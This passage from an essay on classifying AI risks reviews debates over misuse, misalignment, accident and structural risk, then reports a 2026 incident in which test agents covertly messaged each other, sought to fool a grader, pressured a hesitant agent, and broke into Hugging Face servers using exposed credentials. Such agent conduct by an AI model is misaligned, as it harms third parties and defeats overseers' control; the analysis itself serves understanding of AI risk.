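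Grace sorted disasters by who wanted the outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its makers did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but somebody made an error. Bob's purchase meets all three descriptions. He knowingly preferred a good business to a long human future, which sounds like misuse. The AI's values prevailed, which makes it misalignment. And the makers or legislators may have left such a decision to Bob by mistake, which would make it an accident.

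Bob is a poor example of misuse in the stricter sense, because he wishes nobody harm. The structural category, which Grace did not mention, fits his case better, because if he refuses to buy the system, his competitors will still buy it and the future will go much the same way. But Grace stressed that the disaster needed both Bob's choice and an AI with the wrong values, and a purely structural account would leave that out.

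Removing either cause would prevent the harm. Alignment researchers could build a system that does not hoard resources, or lawmakers could make Bob pay for the risk he imposes on other people. Several groups may therefore be able to stop a harm that falls into several categories. But Bob has no reason to pay for either remedy, and the commercial incentive that Critch and Krueger relied on does not help, because this product will serve Bob well for the rest of his life.

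### Whether "accident" hides negligence

David Krueger, Critch's co-author in 2020, argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He objected that "misuse" suggests a villain, when hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. Most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Calling a resulting disaster an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better.

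Rohin Shah replied in the comments that people do blame companies for accidents involving their products. They call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents, for example, and they blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded more like saying that no particular person or company had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when developers have incentives to be less careful.

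Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction more than the terms used for it. In his experience, people who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody would have to want this, and they keep assuming it even after he repeatedly corrects them. He needed some way to say that the people who switched the system on did not want that outcome. He also pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant, assigned plenty of blame.

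Byrnes conceded that existential risk does not divide well into accident and misuse. His counterexample was a war in which two countries each tell an AI to help them win, and the fighting kills everyone. The AIs do nothing their designers had ruled out, and the governments need not be bad actors. But he regarded cases where it is unclear whether an AI did what its designers intended as edge cases, which he could usually set aside.

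Much of this dispute is about the connotations of "accident", and there Shah and Byrnes have the better argument, since people routinely investigate accidents to find out who was at fault. Krueger's stronger point doesn't depend on the choice of word. A company that knows about a danger and goes ahead has not intended the harm, but it has not just been unlucky either. Seb Farquhar, another commenter, placed such cases between accident and misuse. Lawyers call them negligence or recklessness, but a scheme with only accident and misuse has no category for them.

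### When the AI carries out the plan

Richard Ngo, who had adopted a narrow definition of alignment in 2020, later suggested abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a short talk he described as a provocation, he argued that the distinction suits AI systems that are tools but is less useful for agents. In his view, a person misuses an agent by telling it to do something harmful by itself, and after that instruction events look much the same as if the agent had decided to do it.

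He paired technical problems to show how similar they are. A model that behaves well until it switches to a hidden goal resembles one in which somebody has planted a secret trigger, because in both cases certain inputs radically change the model's behavior. AI systems that send each other hidden messages resemble a user with a jailbreak, because in both cases an input gets a model to do something bad.

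Ngo also thought that "misuse" groups together dangers that call for opposite policies. Someone who fears that terrorists will build biological weapons has a reason to oppose publishing model weights. Someone who fears a state's weapons programme might favour publishing them, because the state will have the AI anyway and defenders could then use it too. He proposed a new category, the "misaligned coalition", for any group of people and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He said it would usually not matter whether the people or the AIs were in charge.

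This works better for containing an attack than for preventing the next one. People defending a network can block an intruder without knowing who sent it. Afterwards they need to know whether a customer or a misaligned model was responsible, because closing the customer's account would not fix the model. The new category also leaves out Bob, who buys a useful and presumably legal product and does not try to grab anything.

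### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software and a particular vulnerability, which it has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible.

The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them, mostly stuck on impossible tasks, discovered that they shared a service for installing software and could leave messages there in folder names. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

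Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They started looking for ways to fool this grader, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet. The next day agents used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

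According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained nothing by doing so, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, which they could have submitted days earlier for full marks.

Agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined in because they thought it would help the group. However, the three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

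Each category draws attention to a different cause and a different group of people:

| If one treats the break-in as | The main cause is | The people who should act are |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A tendency to cheat, which training may have strengthened | Alignment researchers |
| An ordinary accident | Impossible tasks and a test network with security holes | Engineers and security staff |
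| Misuse | Not a malicious person, but the absence of safeguards against hacking | The team that runs those safeguards |
| A structural risk | Pressure to develop models quickly | Regulators and lawmakers |

Misalignment is the best single description of the attack. The agents were instructed to use only the intended vulnerability, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack as dangerous actions "that no human directed". OpenAI found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code during one training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

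A defence against misuse might have stopped the attack, even though misuse seems to describe it least well. OpenAI normally runs classifiers that block dangerous hacking, but it had turned them off for the test to measure everything the models could do. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this. OpenAI had no criminal customer to guard against in the test, so a team that thought of the classifiers only as protection against bad customers would have had no reason to object to turning them off.

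The agents also influenced one another in a way that fits Ngo's comparison between jailbreaks and messages from one AI to another. After one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

The structural explanation is the hardest to support. OpenAI alone could have prevented this attack, so the attack fails the strict test for structural risk, as the Tempe crash did. Competition between laboratories might explain why a company would test dangerous models on a weak network, but neither OpenAI's account nor METR's shows that competition was the reason here.

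### Who owned the problem

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

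On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff blocked the vulnerabilities they had found, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. The leaders of the security response had not known about the old board or understood what it meant. OpenAI did not notice the new activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

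This is the clearest evidence so far that a harm can be missed when responsibility is divided between teams. The people who handled the July crash treated it as a security fault and repaired the holes they knew about. More importantly, agents had learned to organise themselves in ways OpenAI had not allowed, and somebody in the company had seen signs of this six weeks earlier. But large organisations lose information for many reasons, and nobody has established that the division between security and alignment was the cause. OpenAI was still reviewing how it had responded, and METR's investigation did not cover that question. Among other changes, OpenAI promised to centralise its incident response.

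No law on AI misuse or misalignment settled who was responsible either. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under a general law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismissed talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleged that OpenAI had put growth before safety and so had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also wrote that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

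Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Both sides of the 2023 argument can find support here. Krueger feared that people would excuse developers by calling disasters accidents, and Bonta evidently thought that stories about rogue AI were having this effect. Shah thought that structural explanations blame nobody, and OpenAI comes close to giving such an explanation when it replies that all the laboratories share the problem. Bonta's claims are still allegations, but they do not depend on choosing a category. He can concentrate on what OpenAI knew and what it did about it, without having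 to prove that anybody wanted Hugging Face hacked.

### What became of structural risk

The break-in involved a company that could have prevented it, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed the structural category for harms where no such person or company exists. In a 2020 essay on AI governance, Dafoe wrote that many analyses of AI risk, including most of those about superintelligence, still looked mainly for misuse and accidents. He compared AI with the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, all of which are hard to blame on any one person or group. He also argued that indirect causes can deserve as much attention as direct ones, since policies against smoking can do more about cancer than chemotherapy.

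Dafoe did not turn this into a list of problems for researchers to solve. He thought any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance was almost certain to fail. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lay in things other than its findings, such as training experts and earning them the trust of people in power. That is a sensible way to prepare for an uncertain future, but it gave technical researchers little they could work on themselves.

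In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tried to include such harms by sorting risks according to who is accountable. Their first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers cases where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. Their real-world example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. They also imagined companies that automate themselves completely to keep up with one another, and end up trading in a closed loop that no longer needs people. As a remedy, they wanted regulators who could monitor how automated companies interact as well as audit each one.

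Two years later, Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside, calling them "a much bigger category" than the others, in which each risk often needs its own approach. They included in the category most harms from Critch and Krueger's case of many people and many AI systems. They still expected much of their technical work to help with structural risks. Dafoe, a co-author, had helped to create the category so that people would stop overlooking these risks, but he and his colleagues now used it to mark out risks that their strategy would not focus on.

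Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), a group that included Krueger, made the fullest attempt to identify what the agendas were missing. *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that deliberate misuse and sudden action by misaligned AI had motivated most work on existential risk, and described how humanity could lose control without either. It argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without human participation. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so companies have to make things that people want.

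Now suppose that AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people. The process might go like this:

1. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that do not, so wages shrink and people have less to spend.
2. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits instead of workers' incomes, and have less reason to care what citizens want.
3. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.
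4. People can no longer win back their influence, because each institution they might use has stopped depending on them.

In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer decide where the economy is going. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food. Bob's story depended on an AI with strange values of its own, but this scenario could happen even if every system did what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning individual systems is not enough, and that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

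The argument is speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because people losing their jobs can still vote, strike and pass laws. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection by claiming that economic and political losses reinforce each other, but they have no example showing that the losses would overcome the resistance. The cover-letter tool's effect on hiring is a real structural case, but it is far too small to show whether they would.

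If the scenario of gradual loss of control is right, it is unclear who should work on it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such a loss as unintentional, with no single agent or event causing it. On that account, much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs. This supports the view that a laboratory's safety team is the wrong group to do it, but does not identify another.

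### Edge cases or the usual case

Byrnes thought he could mostly set unclear cases aside, whereas Grace insisted that hers was a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not "a weird corner case". Each may be right about a different kind of harm. The criminal who used Claude for extortion was misusing it, and a company can mostly tell from that label whom to stop. Most fraud and hacking by customers is probably just as clear, and so are most ordinary software faults.

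Large harms are harder to sort, because they usually happen only after several people fail to stop them. The attack on Hugging Face resulted from impossible tasks, a model that tended to cheat, missing classifiers and a series of misread warnings. If OpenAI had dealt with any one of these, the attack might have failed or stayed small. A catastrophe would probably have at least as many causes. The existential scenarios in Clarke's survey also overlapped.

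Mixed cases therefore probably matter little among everyday harms but a lot among the worst ones, though one break-in and a few imagined futures are weak evidence of how often they will occur. Some are also easier for one organization to manage than others. OpenAI can give one team the authority to stop a test, whether the warning concerns security or alignment, but no company can give a team that authority over Bob and all his competitors.
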